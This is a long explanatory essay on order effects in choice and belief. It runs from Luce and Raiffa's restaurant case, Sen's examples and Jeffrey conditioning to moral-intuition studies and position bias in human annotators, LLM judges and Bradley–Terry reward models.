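Order can also change the items. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, imagine a pundit who gives a serious opinion if you interview him first, but who adopts wild views if you talk to his rival first, because he is so insulted. You then hear different opinions in the two orders, so there is no reason to expect the same conclusion from both.

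### When the menu is evidence

In their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa describe a man who walks into an unfamiliar restaurant. The waiter offers him salmon for $2.50 or steak for $4. He would order steak in a first-rate restaurant, but he isn't sure about this one, so he asks for the salmon. The waiter then returns and says the kitchen also has snails and frogs' legs. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak.

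The new dishes suggest a better restaurant. Suppose salmon is worth 6 to the diner anywhere, while steak is worth 10 in a good restaurant and 2 in a bad one. If he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the restaurant is good, steak is worth 4.4 on average and he should order salmon. If good restaurants are four times as likely as bad ones to serve snails and frogs' legs, seeing them on the menu raises that chance to 63 per cent. Steak is now worth about 7.1 on average, so he should switch.

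The diner's choices violate the rule that someone who picks a dish from a long menu should also pick it from any shorter menu that includes it. This rule is the counterpart of regularity for a person whose choices don't vary at random. Luce and Raiffa kept the rule by limiting it to cases where the added options give the chooser no new information about the world.

In the 1990s the economist Amartya Sen described cases that this limit doesn't cover. In one, a dinner guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the bowl, so she politely takes nothing. If there had been two, she would have taken one. She could then have eaten an apple without depriving somebody else, although she would have learned nothing about the first apple from the presence of the second.

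Another of Sen's characters wants as much cake as he can get without taking the largest slice. Offered two slices, he takes the smaller. If his host adds a third that is larger than both, he takes the larger of the original two. He pursues the same clear aim both times, yet no fixed ranking of the slices could explain both choices.

Sen also describes a man who accepts an invitation to tea from somebody he barely knows, but would go home if the host offered him a choice of tea or cocaine. This case resembles the restaurant case, because he learns something about the host from the offer. The apple and cake cases are harder for a defender of IIA, because nobody in them learns anything.

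Sen concluded that an observer cannot tell whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do.

### Describing the options differently

A defender of IIA can reply that the guest faced different options in the two cases. With one apple in the bowl, she could take the last apple or take nothing. With two, she could take an apple and leave one for somebody else, or take nothing. Since taking the last apple and leaving one behind are different acts, she can decline the last apple but take one when another would be left, without violating IIA.

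But anyone who seems to violate IIA could give the same reply. The shopper could say that buying the $1.80 beer when a worse one is on sale is a different act from buying it when none is. If the description of an option can mention any of the other options, no choices could violate IIA.

In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, the philosopher John Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it is reasonable to prefer one to the other. It is reasonable to care whether there is an apple left for somebody else, so the guest's options do differ. It is much harder to explain why anyone should care which unsold beer stood next to the one she is drinking at home.

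This gives IIA some content again, but that content depends on a judgment about what people may reasonably care about. Somebody who thinks table manners are silly might call the guest inconsistent, and her choices alone could not show who was right. The judgment can also be difficult. Simonson's students, for example, were more susceptible to decoys when they expected to justify their choices. A decoy gives such a student a reason to choose the target, though the reason has nothing to do with how much she will enjoy the beer.

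More detailed descriptions also make preferences harder to test. Nobody can offer the guest a direct choice between taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving another, because the bowl can't contain both one apple and two. An economist would have to ask her which she prefers instead of watching what she does.

### Evidence that is hard to put into words

It can also be hard to say what counts as the same evidence. In its usual form, Bayes' rule assumes that people become certain of something, such as that a witness said he saw the defendant. Experience is often less definite. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the example of someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It seems green but might be blue, and she can't say exactly what about its appearance changed her mind.

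Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). If the experience changes her probability for a claim E to x, then her probability for any other claim H becomes

$$P'(H) = P(H \mid E)\,x + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,(1-x)$$

For example, E could be "the cloth is green" and H "the cloth is silk". She keeps her opinion of how likely the cloth is to be silk if it is green and if it is not, and changes only the weights on the two cases. If x is 1, the rule gives the same answer as ordinary conditioning on E.

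In *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, Wagner discusses a set of probabilities that shows how order can matter under this rule. Applied to the cloth, the probabilities are 10 per cent for green silk, 20 per cent for green cotton, 40 per cent for blue silk and 30 per cent for blue cotton. The buyer therefore starts out 30 per cent confident that the cloth is green and 50 per cent confident that it is silk.

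Suppose she looks at the cloth and becomes 50 per cent confident that it is green. The rule multiplies her confidence in each green possibility by 5/3 and in each blue one by 5/7. Silk is less likely if the cloth is green, so her confidence in silk falls to 45.2 per cent. She then feels the cloth and becomes 50 per cent confident that it is silk, which lowers her confidence in green to 48.9 per cent.

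Now suppose that she feels the cloth first and is still 50 per cent confident that it is silk, so nothing changes. She then looks at it and becomes 50 per cent confident that it is green, and her confidence in silk falls to 45.2 per cent.

| | Green silk | Green cotton | Blue silk | Blue cotton | All green | All silk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
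| After looking, then feeling | 18.4% | 30.4% | 31.6% | 19.6% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| After feeling, then looking | 16.7% | 33.3% | 28.6% | 21.4% | 50.0% | 45.2% |

Her final beliefs differ between the two orders, even though in both, looking made her 50 per cent confident of green and feeling made her 50 per cent confident of silk. If these figures describe her evidence, Jeffrey's rule makes rational belief depend on the order in which the evidence arrives.

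The philosopher Hartry Field showed in 1978 how to avoid this conclusion. A person's new probability combines what she has just learned with what she believed before, so it doesn't measure the new evidence alone. A better measure is the Bayes factor, the new odds divided by the old odds. When the buyer feels the cloth after looking at it, her odds on silk rise from 19:23 to even, a factor of about 1.21. When she feels it first, her odds are even before and after, so the factor is 1. She therefore learned something from feeling the cloth only when she had already looked at it.

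If feeling the cloth has a factor of 1.21 in both orders, the difference disappears. Feeling it first now raises her confidence in silk to about 55 per cent. Looking at it then multiplies her odds on green by 7/3, as before, and she ends at 48.9 per cent for green and 50 per cent for silk, the same as in the other order.

Wagner points out that people who find the original result troubling assume two things. The first is that the same new learning should lead to the same final belief, which seems right. The second is that the same new learning always produces the same new probability, which he calls "profoundly mistaken". Rudolf Carnap had already made this point to Jeffrey in letters in the late 1950s.

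It matters that the measure uses odds. Jeffrey once suggested dividing the new probability by the old one instead. In the example, feeling the cloth first would then raise the probability of silk from 50 to 55.3 per cent and lower that of cotton from 50 to 45.7, for an impossible total of 100.9 per cent. According to Wagner, Jeffrey later saw the problem and rescaled the figures to add up to 100.

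### The dispute over Field's answer

Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that Field's method has an absurd consequence if a given experience always has the same factor. If the buyer looked at the cloth ten times by the same candle, and each look multiplied her odds on green by 7/3, she would end up more than 99.9 per cent confident that it was green, although she had seen nothing new since the first look. The natural reply is that a repeated look has a factor close to 1. But then the factor measures what she has newly learned, and we can't determine it from the sensation alone.

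Frank Döring argued in 1999 that Field's version removes the order effect but fails as an account of how people should take in new evidence. Marc Lange defended Jeffrey's original rule a year later by asking what the buyer would have to experience in each order. After feeling the cloth, she was 50 per cent confident that it was silk in both cases, but before feeling it she had been 45.2 per cent confident in one case and 50 per cent in the other. The cloth must therefore have felt a little silky in the first case and neutral in the second. Reversing the stated probabilities does not reverse the experiences behind them, so on Lange's view the rule does not produce different results from the same evidence.

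*Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (2019) argues that this defence replaces one problem with another. In ordinary conditioning, the input is a claim, such as "the label says silk", that a person can learn before or after another claim. The inputs to Jeffrey's rule are new probabilities, which already depend on the person's earlier beliefs. The paper concludes that the rule is defective, either because its answers depend on the order of its inputs or because it takes the wrong kind of input.

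In 2009 Jonathan Weisberg raised a problem that is harder to solve by choosing a better measure. Suppose the buyer learns that the candle makes everything look green. If she learns this before she looks at the cloth, she should pay little attention to its apparent colour. If she learns it afterwards, she should return to roughly the opinion she had before looking. But if she originally thought the candle and the colour of the cloth were unrelated, Jeffrey's rule keeps them unrelated in her opinion after she looks. Learning about the candle then can't change her confidence that the cloth is green, which stays at 50 per cent.

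Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to the wrong possibilities. Looking at the cloth should also affect what the buyer thinks about the candle, because either could make the cloth look green, so she should apply the rule to combinations of cloth and candle. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, accepts that the existing rules don't cover evidence whose meaning depends on other beliefs, and proposes a new rule that does.

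These disputes do little to justify recency in a juror who has read the same eight statements as everybody else. Her evidence includes definite sentences that she can read in either order. Jeffrey's examples show that it can be hard to say what a person has learned from an experience, but they don't show that order can justify different beliefs in two people who have learned the same things.

An example from Pettigrew and Weisberg helps to explain why averaging produces order effects. A reader is 40 per cent confident that candidate X will win an election, and an equally well-informed columnist puts the chance at 80 per cent. Averaging the two gives 60 per cent, while multiplying the odds, 2:3 by 4:1, gives 8:3, or about 73 per cent.

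Suppose the reader is also 50 per cent confident that candidate Y will win a different seat and 30 per cent confident that both candidates will win. Another columnist gives Y a 60 per cent chance. If the reader averages each columnist's opinion with her own and uses Jeffrey's rule to adjust her other beliefs, she ends up at about 59 per cent for Y if she reads the column about X first and 63 per cent if she reads the column about Y first. If she multiplies the odds instead, she ends up at 72 per cent in either order.

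Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that multiplying the odds is the only method that guarantees this while meeting four conditions. The method must treat both opinions equally, and its result must not jump suddenly as the opinions change. It must leave two people who are both at 50 per cent where they are, and give a higher result when one of them becomes more confident while the other stays at 50. Pettigrew and Weisberg don't claim that the method is always best. If the reader and the columnist had formed their opinions from the same poll, for instance, multiplying their odds would count the poll twice.

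### Limited memory

A person may need a method that depends on order because she can't remember everything. Suppose a juror remembers only whether she leans towards guilt, leans towards innocence or is undecided. Each incriminating item moves her one step towards guilt, each exonerating item moves her one step towards innocence, and she can't go beyond either end. If she starts undecided and hears two incriminating items and then two exonerating ones, she leans towards guilt after the first item, stays there after the second, returns to undecided after the third and ends up leaning towards innocence. In the reverse order, she ends up leaning towards guilt.

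With better memory, she would have seen that the items balanced. But someone who can remember so little may have no better method, and a more complicated one could lead to more mistakes overall. The economist Andrea Wilson showed in 2014 that even the best way of using a very limited memory can produce familiar biases, including confirmation bias. Anchoring has a similar defense in models of limited effort.

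This can justify the juror's method without justifying her verdict. She isn't to blame for forgetting, but the evidence supports the defendant's guilt equally well in either order. He has good reason to complain if he was convicted because of the order of the witnesses.

The defence also depends on what help is available. A juror who can take notes doesn't have to rely on a memory with only three states, and a court that forbids notes is responsible for some of the resulting order effects. A judge who knows that she tends to overweight the last speaker could reread the file in reverse before deciding. This takes time, so it may make sense for a criminal conviction but not for a minor decision.

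### Do order effects discredit moral intuitions?

Philosophers often test moral theories against imagined cases. In the best-known case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Many people think diverting the trolley is acceptable but pushing the person is wrong, and philosophers have used these reactions as evidence about when causing harm is permissible.

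People tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly if they have just considered pushing somebody, perhaps because they want their answers to be consistent. But the order of the cases is not evidence of whether either act is wrong. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that such effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support.

Philosophers are also susceptible to order effects, even though they have thought about these cases before. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside academia. They varied the order of pairs of cases about three distinctions: harm as a means versus harm as a side effect, acting versus failing to act, and lucky versus unlucky outcomes of the same behaviour. Order effects were of similar size in all three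 groups. The order of the cases also substantially influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

In a follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether careful thought would help. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the order effects, and philosophers were again no less susceptible than other academics. Even philosophers who said they were experts on these issues did no better.

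*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed these findings. It also describes a study of five biases in moral cases, including the decoy effect. Specialists in ethics showed some of these biases, though in some cases they did slightly better than other people.

The effects may still be too small to matter. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) argues that the evidence does not show that moral intuitions are unreliable enough to cause serious problems for moral philosophy. She estimates that roughly 80 per cent of the intuitions in the experiments would have been the same under a different order or wording.

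However, most of these experiments were between-subjects, so they give only a minimum for how many individuals would change their answers. Suppose that 60 per cent of people call an act wrong in one order and 40 per cent in the other. At least 20 per cent must be sensitive to order, but everyone could be, if 60 per cent would call the act wrong only in the first order and the other 40 per cent only in the second. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this objection in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They ran a within-subjects experiment and concluded that it strengthened the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments.

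Even Demaree-Cotton's figure could matter to a theory that depends on several intuitions. If a moral question has one right answer, anyone whose answer changes with the order must be wrong in one of the two orders. If 20 per cent of people change their answers this way and the order is random, at least 10 per cent of answers will be wrong. The chance that five independent intuitions are all right is then at most 59 per cent. It could be much lower, since an intuition can be wrong even when order doesn't affect it.

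Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, question whether order effects are mistakes. They argue that the requirement these effects are said to violate is ambiguous. On one reading, there is good evidence that people violate it, but the requirement is false. On the other, the evidence that people violate it is weak, and if the requirement were correct, it would also discredit deliberation, testimony, memory and perception.

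Even jurors who follow Bayes' rule can disagree halfway through the evidence, so it matters when people give their answers. Someone who judges the diverted trolley after considering the push has thought about one more case than someone who judges it first, and may have noticed something the two cases have in common. A difference between their answers could therefore come from reasonable learning.

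A stricter experiment would ask both people about both cases again at the end. Schwitzgebel and Cushman came close to this by asking philosophers about general principles after they had all seen the same cases. The order of the cases still affected their answers, and reasonable learning from the cases is a poor explanation for that. Some philosophers may have chosen principles that fitted their earlier answers, but if those answers depended on the order, fitting them does not make the principles more likely to be right.

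The comparison with memory and perception is a better argument against total scepticism about intuitions. People's memories of an event also depend on what they heard beforehand, but we check important memories against other evidence rather than conclude that memory is worthless. A philosopher could likewise present cases to several people in different orders and give less weight to intuitions that often change with the order.

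### Telling people that chance decided

Researchers can test whether people are treating the order as information by telling them that a coin toss decided it. If people believe this, and the order can't affect the items themselves, they have no reason to draw conclusions from the order. An order effect that remains after everyone has seen the same items is then much harder to defend.

Some of the evidence meets this standard. Jurors at the Queen Elisabeth Competition know that the playing order is drawn by lot, yet later players ranked higher. This looks like an error by the jurors unless late slots help people play better. Sarnoff's participants knew that they were drawing cards at random, yet some overreacted to a conflicting last card. The effect of random anchors also looks like an error, as with the German lawyers who rolled dice before choosing a prison sentence.

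If an effect disappears after the announcement, people were probably treating the order as information, but they may still have given it the wrong weight. A traveller might be 99 per cent sure that the first hotel in the guidebook was better when she should have been only 80 per cent sure. She would still drop to 50 per cent on learning that a coin toss had decided the order.

Researchers could test decoys in the same way, by telling shoppers that a computer had picked the third beer at random, so that they could no longer take it as a sign of what other customers like. But an added option can also give people other good reasons to change their choice. If a computer had filled the fruit bowl at random and put only one apple in it, Sen's guest would still have a good reason to leave it for somebody else. An experimenter would therefore also have to ask people whether the added option changed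 anything they care about, and what. The guest could answer that a second apple lets her eat one without depriving anyone. A shopper who buys beer only for herself, and can say only that her beer is better than the decoy, hasn't given a reason to prefer it to the other beer.

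## Order in side-by-side comparisons by people and language models

To learn which responses people prefer, developers of language models often collect preference labels, each of which records which of two responses to a prompt a rater picked. These labels train a reward model, which scores new responses to guide the language model's training. Because the rater has to read one response before the other, her choice can depend on the responses' positions as well as their quality. A tendency to prefer a response because of its position is called position bias.

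*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how people produced one public set of labels. Annotators first rated each response on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then chose one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and gave their reasons. They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't call them equally good, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. Usually at least three annotators judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely.

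A language model can do the same job. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, gave a model instructions, a text and two summaries numbered 1 and 2, and asked which summary was better. They didn't just take the model's answer. They looked up the probabilities it assigned to answering "1" and "2", and rescaled them to add up to 1:

$$\text{label for summary 1} = \frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_2}$$

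If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.45 and "2" a probability of 0.30, with the rest spread over other words, the label is 0.6 for the first summary and 0.4 for the second. Such a label also records how strongly the model preferred one summary to the other.

### The swap test

In a swap test, a researcher shows a judge the same two responses twice, switching their positions the second time. The judge's verdict is consistent if it picks the same response both times, whereas picking the same position both times means choosing a different response each time.

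Researchers can report the results as consistency or as first-place share. Consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same response in both orders. First-place share is the share of all verdicts, across both orders, that favor the response shown first. The table shows three invented judges, each of whom compared 100 pairs in both orders and so gave 200 verdicts.

| Judge | Same response both times | First place both times | Second place both times | Consistency | First-place share |
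|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 120 of 200, or 60% |
| B | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 100 of 200, or 50% |
| C | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 100 of 200, or 50% |

Judge B chooses the first and second options equally often, but its choice changes with the order in 40 of the 100 pairs. Judge A clearly favours the first option but is more consistent. A researcher who reported only the first-place share would conclude that B was a better judge than A, and couldn't tell B from C.

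If f is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first place both times, and s the share in which it picks the second place both times, then

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - f - s, \qquad \text{first-place share} = \frac{1 + f - s}{2}$$

The two kinds of inconsistency add up in the first formula but cancel in the second, as opposite order effects among jurors can.

Randomness can make a judge inconsistent even when order has no effect. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would have a consistency and a first-place share of 50 per cent each. To separate randomness from position bias, a researcher should also repeat some comparisons without swapping the responses.

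### Human annotators

In the HelpSteer2 data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent. The remaining tasks were tied after averaging. The gap of 5.1 percentage points is a difference between shares of all tasks, not the percentage of labels that were wrong. Among tasks with a winner, the second response won about 53 per cent. The analysis covered roughly 9,000 tasks, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

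Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Stronger models may have written the second response more often, in which case annotators were right to prefer it. Or the response annotators read later may have made a stronger impression on them, which would be a recency effect. This was not a swap test, so the gap alone can't show which explanation is correct.

The helpfulness ratings show a similar gap. The second response had the higher rating in 39.3 per cent of tasks and the first in 33.9 per cent. This pattern would appear if the second responses were better, but recency could also produce it, because the annotators could see both responses when they rated them.

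Most of the 5.1-point gap came from weak preferences. Annotators called the second response slightly better in 18.5 per cent of tasks and the first slightly better in 14.8 per cent, a difference of 3.7 points. We would expect this if order mattered mainly when the responses were close, but also if the models behind the second responses were only a little stronger.

If recency explains the whole gap, order must have affected the result in at least 5.1 per cent of tasks. The share could be much higher, because choices by annotators who favoured the first position would have offset some of those by annotators who favoured the second, as in judge B's results. A researcher could find out by showing each pair in one order to half of its annotators and in the reverse order to the rest.

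### Language models as judges

Position bias was severe in some early model judges. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and others reported a bias of 25 to 75 per cent for GPT-4 and Claude, and Wang and colleagues call their own gap small by comparison. The results are only roughly comparable because nobody swapped the order of the HelpSteer2 responses.

Lee and colleagues ran a swap test on three sizes of PaLM 2, a model family Google released in 2023. The models compared summaries of Reddit posts. The last two columns of the table come from applying the formulas above to the published figures.

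| Model | Same place both times | Place it usually chose in those cases | Consistency | First-place share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 18% | First (94%) | 82% | 58% |
| Small | 21% | Second (91%) | 79% | 41% |
| Extra-small | 56% | Second (99%) | 44% | 23% |

The extra-small model was less consistent than a coin toss. The large and small models were about equally consistent, but one tended to favor the first option and the other the second.

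Randomness can't explain much of this, because the researchers set the models' temperature to 0. The bias remained even though the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at judging the content and so depend less on position. This fits the results, although three models from one family are not enough to establish a general rule.

The test may also have understated the problem, because the researchers kept only pairs in which human annotators strongly preferred one summary. The models would probably have changed their verdicts more often on pairs that people found hard to choose between.

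More recent measurements vary widely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested five judges on six sets of response pairs for which the better response was known. They presented the responses in one fixed order, in the reverse order, and in a random mixture of the two. The table gives the difference between a judge's best and worst accuracy across these three arrangements, in percentage points. PPE-IFEval tests whether judges can tell which response followed the user's instructions.

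| Judge | Difference on PPE-IFEval | Average difference on all six sets |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 46.2 | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B, based on DeepSeek | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| RM-R1-7B, based on Qwen | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Rubric-RM | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 1.0 | 1.3 |

RRM-7B, a small reward model that reasons before it chooses, was right on 75.8 per cent of the PPE-IFEval pairs in one order and 29.6 per cent in the reverse order. The most stable model was the researchers' own, Rubric-ARM, which they had trained with the order of the responses shuffled.

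A gap as large as RRM-7B's also implies that, in each fixed order, the better responses were mostly in one position. If they had come first in exactly half of the pairs, reversing every pair would have left a biased judge's accuracy about the same, because the judge would have gained on one half what it lost on the other.

If the better responses were all in one position, RRM-7B picked the better response 75.8 per cent of the time when it was in the position the model favoured. When the better response was in the other position, the model picked it 29.6 per cent of the time and chose the response in the favoured position the other 70.4 per cent. The two accuracies average 52.7 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Anyone who tested the model only in the favourable order would have thought it fairly competent. If the better responses were not all in one position, the model depended on position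 even more than these figures indicate.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. Yagubyan reports that the first answer won most trials on 21 questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini. The GPT-4.1-mini result could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two judges.

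Even the count of 21 may not measure position bias. The study describes "A" as the answer shown first, but also uses "Response A" for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote. According to the study, the order changed at random between trials, so a judge that consistently preferred one answer would have picked each position about half the time. Yet on at least half of the questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in 96 per cent or more of the trials. Either it chose almost entirely by position, or "A" means its own answer, wherever that answer appeared. In the second case, the count of 21 shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred its own answers. Yagubyan concedes that such self-preference could partly explain the result.

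Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used a newer judge, GPT-5.2, to rank responses from five models to each of 3,000 questions. The judge ranked each set five times, with the responses in a new random order each time. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, averaged 0.776 between two rankings of the same set. On average, two rankings ordered roughly 11 per cent of the pairs of responses differently. Both randomness in the judge's output and the order of presentation contributed to that disagreement, so it doesn't show how large either effect was. One of the five models was also consistently the worst, which made some of the comparisons easy.

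### Close pairs and the direction of the bias

Position bias should matter most when the two responses are almost equally good. Suppose a judge scores each response out of 10 and adds half a point to whichever comes first. A response worth 7.0 then beats one worth 6.8 if it comes first, by 7.5 to 6.8, but loses by 7.3 to 7.0 if it comes second. A response worth 8 beats one worth 6 in either order. In general, if the responses are worth q_A and q_B and the bonus for the favoured place is b, the order decides the verdict when

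$$|q_A - q_B| < b$$

The same bonus can therefore change many verdicts in a set of close pairs and none in a set of clear ones. Two studies of the same judge can report very different consistency if one used closer pairs.

The evidence mostly supports this. A 2025 study by Lin Shi and others, cited in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), found that the difference in quality between two responses had a significant effect on position bias, while the difference in length did not. The HelpSteer2 annotators also leaned most towards the second response when their preference was slight.

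Yagubyan found that verdicts on close pairs varied across repeated trials, but this is weaker evidence of an order effect. The answers were close by design, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On 15 of the 29 questions, an average of 23.6 per cent of trials went against the majority verdict. When Yagubyan set the temperature to 0, the average over all questions fell from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, so much of the instability came from randomness in the models' output. Position is only one of many small influences that can change the verdict on a close pair.

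Forcing annotators to choose may make order effects worse. When two HelpSteer2 responses had the same helpfulness rating, the combined verdict still favoured one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. Some of these verdicts will reflect real differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to show. But an annotator who sees no difference and can't declare a tie could fall back on the order of the responses.

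The size of the quality gap explains why a judge's bias affects some pairs more than others, but not why one judge prefers the first position and another the second. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' explanation that larger models have better judgment could explain why the large PaLM 2 model was more consistent than the extra-small one, but not why they leaned in opposite directions. Both models judged the same kind of summary in the same format, so the cause probably lies in the models themselves. The right answer may have come first more often in one model's training examples and last more often in another's. Researchers could test this by training copies of a model on examples that differ only in where the right answer appears.

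### The order of a rubric

A judge can also score one response at a time with a rubric, which lists criteria or describes what each score means. There is no second response to swap places with the first, but the judge still chooses from a list of scores, and a score's position in that list may affect the choice.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues tested this with six openly available models and four sets of texts, including stories and news summaries. The models gave each text a score from 1 to 5, using a written description of each score. The researchers listed the five descriptions in ten different orders, so that every score appeared twice in each position. An unbiased judge would therefore choose each position 20 per cent of the time, whatever scores the texts deserved.

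On the news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4 per cent of the time and the first place 11.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first place, choosing it 27.8 per cent of the time and the last place 16.8 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. The models received the same prompts, so the layout alone can't explain the differences between them. The bias remained, and was somewhat stronger on average, when the researchers wrote the descriptions as prose instead of a list.

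The direction of a model's position bias can also change with the task. Gemma-3-12B chose the option in the last position more often than the first when it scored stories, but did the reverse on a set of general questions. A developer who measures a judge's bias on one kind of text can't safely assume it will be the same on another.

The number of possible scores also affects the bias. When the same test used scales of two, three, five and nine points, five of the six models showed the least bias with three or five points. Gemma-3-27B's bias roughly doubled between the five-point and the nine-point scale, so a finer scale doesn't necessarily give a more precise judgment.

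The order of the criteria has a separate effect. The researchers rotated the criteria in prompts that asked for scores on several at once, such as coherence and fluency, and kept everything else the same. A criterion's position had a significant effect on its average score in 58 of 60 tests, whereas chance would produce only about three significant results. The largest difference between a criterion's best and worst positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, though comparing the best with the worst exaggerates the difference a little because some positions score higher by chance.

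This resembles the effect of question order in a survey. The judge writes its scores one after another, so it can read its coherence score when it scores fluency. It may then make the second score consistent with the first, as people did with the questions about American and Communist reporters. The experiment measured the change in the scores but didn't establish that this was the cause.

Small changes in scores can also change which response wins. In three of the sets, each prompt had four candidate responses. The researchers compared rankings based on the usual order of the score descriptions with rankings averaged over the ten orders. The top candidate changed on 15 to 41 per cent of prompts, depending on the judge and the set of texts. Like judge B, GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no overall preference for any place but was inconsistent about individual responses. Its top candidate changed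 on 21 to 38 per cent of prompts.

Part of this change may come from ties. When four responses are scored in whole numbers from 1 to 5, two or more will often share the top score in the usual order, and averaging over ten orders can separate them.

### Drift during a session

A rater who judges hundreds of responses in a day may gradually change her standards. A response she would have given a 4 in the morning might get a 3 in the afternoon. This drift differs from contrast with the previous response, which depends on what she has just read, not on how long she has been working.

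Drift can distort ratings more easily than comparisons. If a rater becomes stricter over the day and takes a point off every response she rates in the afternoon, those responses look worse than the ones she rated in the morning. But when she compares two responses side by side, both lose a point and her preference stays the same. Drift can distort a comparison only if it affects the two responses differently. For example, a tired rater might skim whichever response comes second, in which case her position bias would grow over the day, or she might come to prefer short responses after reading many long ones.

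Later performers in music and skating contests tend to receive higher scores, which shows that marks can change over a long series. But contest judges may be holding back their highest marks, and an annotator who doesn't have to choose a winner has less reason to do this. The idea that annotators' standards drift in the same way is therefore only a hypothesis.

To test whether annotators' judgments change during a session, a researcher could randomly place the same pairs early in some annotators' sessions and late in others'. Showing each annotator the same pair twice would require fewer people, but annotators might remember their first answers. The researcher should also vary which response comes first, to see whether annotators favour one position more strongly as the session goes on, as well as whether their ratings rise or fall.

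A model judge that receives each pair in a new prompt, with no record of the earlier ones, can't drift in this way. It might drift if a developer puts many responses into one prompt to save money. The effect of the order of criteria makes this plausible, but in those experiments the judge scored only one response per prompt, so they don't show whether a judge's standard changes from one response to the next.

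## How comparison order can bias a reward model

A reward model's training data usually contain the prompt, the response the annotator chose and the one she rejected, but not the order in which she read them. If the order influenced her choice, the reward model is still trained on that choice as if it reflected only quality. How much harm this does depends mainly on whether the order is related to any feature of the responses.

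### Adding order to the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model turns choices into scores. It gives each response a score, s, and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function. A score difference of 0 gives each response a 50 per cent chance, a difference of 1 gives the better response 73.1 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives it 88.1 per cent. This is Luce's rule for two options, with each option's value equal to e to the power of its score.

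In a reward model, a neural network produces the scores. For each pair, Wang and colleagues trained theirs on the HelpSteer2 labels by minimising

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where r is the network's score for a response. This loss is small when the network scores the chosen response well above the rejected one.

To include position, one can add a constant, b, that favours the first place:

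$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B + ab)$$

Here a is 1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second, so a negative b gives an advantage to whichever option comes second. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for language models that act as judges, with a separate b for each judge. It cites a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver as an earlier source of the idea.

Suppose one response is better by 1 and b is 0.5. If a developer fits the ordinary model, which omits b, to many choices, her estimate of the difference will depend on where the better response appeared.

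| Position of the better response | How often it wins | Recovered difference |
|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| Always first | 81.8% | 1.50 |
| Random | 72.0% | 0.94 |
| Always second | 62.2% | 0.50 |

When the order is random, the better response wins 81.8 per cent of one half of the comparisons and 62.2 per cent of the other half. The average is 72.0 per cent, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.94.

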